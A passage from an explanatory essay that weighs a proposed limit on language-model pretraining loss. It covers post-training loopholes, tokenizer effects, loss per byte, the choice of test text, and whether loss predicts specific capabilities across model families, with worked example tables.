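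Developers could also stop pretraining just before the limit and count the remaining training as post-training. The boundary between the two is not sharp, as the Olmo 3 team's extra training stage on mathematics and code shows. A workable rule would have to specify when to measure the model and whether to measure it again after any later training on predicting text.

A limit on loss alone would allow the second option, which is the subject of Kaplan's third drawback. A developer that could no longer improve prediction would put more money and computation into reinforcement learning. Ivanov's 52% reflects the effort that developers put into post-training when they could also improve their base models, so it could be too low under such a limit. It could also be too high, if post-training runs out of easy gains on a base model that never improves.

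More reinforcement learning would probably also make model families less alike, because each developer chooses which skills to reward. Models with the same loss could then differ more in their capabilities. A limit on loss could therefore weaken the relationship between loss and capabilities that was meant to justify the limit.

Pachocki's proposal leaves room for measurements besides perplexity, which could include tests of the finished model. Davidmanheim agrees that a limit on pretraining alone would be insufficient. These tests would cover what a pretraining limit misses, but developers would again have to decide which capabilities to test for, and loss was attractive partly because it avoided that decision.

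### Comparing loss between developers

Pachocki wants developers to use perplexity to compare their models, but calculating it the same way is not enough to make the results comparable. Davidmanheim objects that Anthropic's tokenizer splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's does. This lowers the loss per token, so Anthropic's models would appear closer to any fixed limit than equally capable models from OpenAI.

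Suppose two models predict the same 400-byte text equally well, so that their total loss on it is 100.

| | First tokenizer | Second tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss | 100 | 100 |
| Number of tokens | 100 | 130 |
| Loss per token | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Loss per byte | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A limit of 0.80 per token would allow the first model and stop the second. Their difference of 0.23 comes entirely from how the text is divided into tokens, yet it is as large as the whole drop from GPT-3.5 to the model that made breakthroughs in mathematics.

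Loss per byte solves this problem. Computers store text as bytes, usually one for each English letter or punctuation mark, and the number of bytes does not depend on the tokenizer. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes gives 0.25 for both models. Researchers often divide again by ln 2, or about 0.69, to convert the result to bits, which gives 0.36 bits per byte. Three OpenAI employees answered the objection by saying that the company had not made a specific proposal and that such an adjustment would be easy.

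The same issue may affect OpenAI's own curve. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used one tokenizer, and GPT-4o introduced another. Don't Worry About the Vase warns that the published figures may not correct for this. If the newer tokenizer split OpenAI's code into 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicted the code as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91. An uncorrected curve would then hide some of the progress made between 2023 and 2025 and make loss look less relevant to that period than it was.

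Choosing the text is harder than correcting for tokenizers. Du and colleagues' models rose above chance on MMLU at a loss of about 2.2 on a mixture of English and Chinese, whereas GPT-3.5 had a loss of 0.99 on source code. Code is easier to predict because it is repetitive and has fixed syntax, so comparing these losses doesn't show which model was better. OpenAI cannot easily share its internal code with competitors, and a shared test text could end up in training data once it became public.

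The philosopher Toby Ord objected to OpenAI's choice of code because recent models train on more of it, which would lower their loss on code by more than their general ability improved. He also worried that the shape of the curve was an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of unseen text is small. Ivanov's results are partly reassuring, because his main estimate hardly changed whether he measured loss on web pages, code or a miscellaneous mixture. However, he tested open-weight models, so his results cannot rule out a distortion in OpenAI's figures.

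Each developer could avoid the comparison by tracking its own models on a fixed private text. Don't Worry About the Vase considers this good enough to begin with, because how loss changes within one model family is already informative. But each company would then need its own limit. Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70 applies to OpenAI's code and tokenizer, so it doesn't show where Anthropic's or Google's models will gain the capabilities he expects.

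### What loss can put in order

When models are trained with the same recipe, loss is a good guide to which of two is more capable. If the developer has already measured when smaller models in the family gain a skill, loss also helps predict roughly when later ones will gain it. Across families, loss per byte on the same text is a fair guide to the general strength of base models, but a much less reliable guide to particular capabilities, because models can reach the same average loss in different ways.

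In this invented example, half of the bytes in the test text are prose and half are code. Loss is in units per four bytes. A model can translate once its loss on prose is below 0.9, and it can fix software bugs once its loss on code is below 0.7.

| | Loss on prose | Loss on code | Average | Translates | Fixes bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family A | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | No | Yes |
| Family B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Yes | No |

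Both families have the same average loss, but each has acquired the capability that the other lacks. A limit of 0.75 meant to keep models from fixing bugs would work for family B, but family A would already be able to fix bugs by the time it reached the limit. This happens even though each capability here appears at a fixed loss on the relevant kind of text, because the limit applies to the average.

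In Ivanov's data, losses on the three broad mixtures of text correlated strongly across models, but losses on some individual datasets correlated less strongly. Broad averages therefore hide some specialization, and dangerous capabilities such as developing browser exploits or designing proteins depend on much narrower material than web pages or code in general.

Researchers could measure this directly by recording each base model's loss per byte on many kinds of text and the tasks it can do after the same brief fine-tuning. They could then compare the losses at which each family begins to pass a given task. Ivanov has published the code for measuring loss on open-weight models, so the comparison could start with those.
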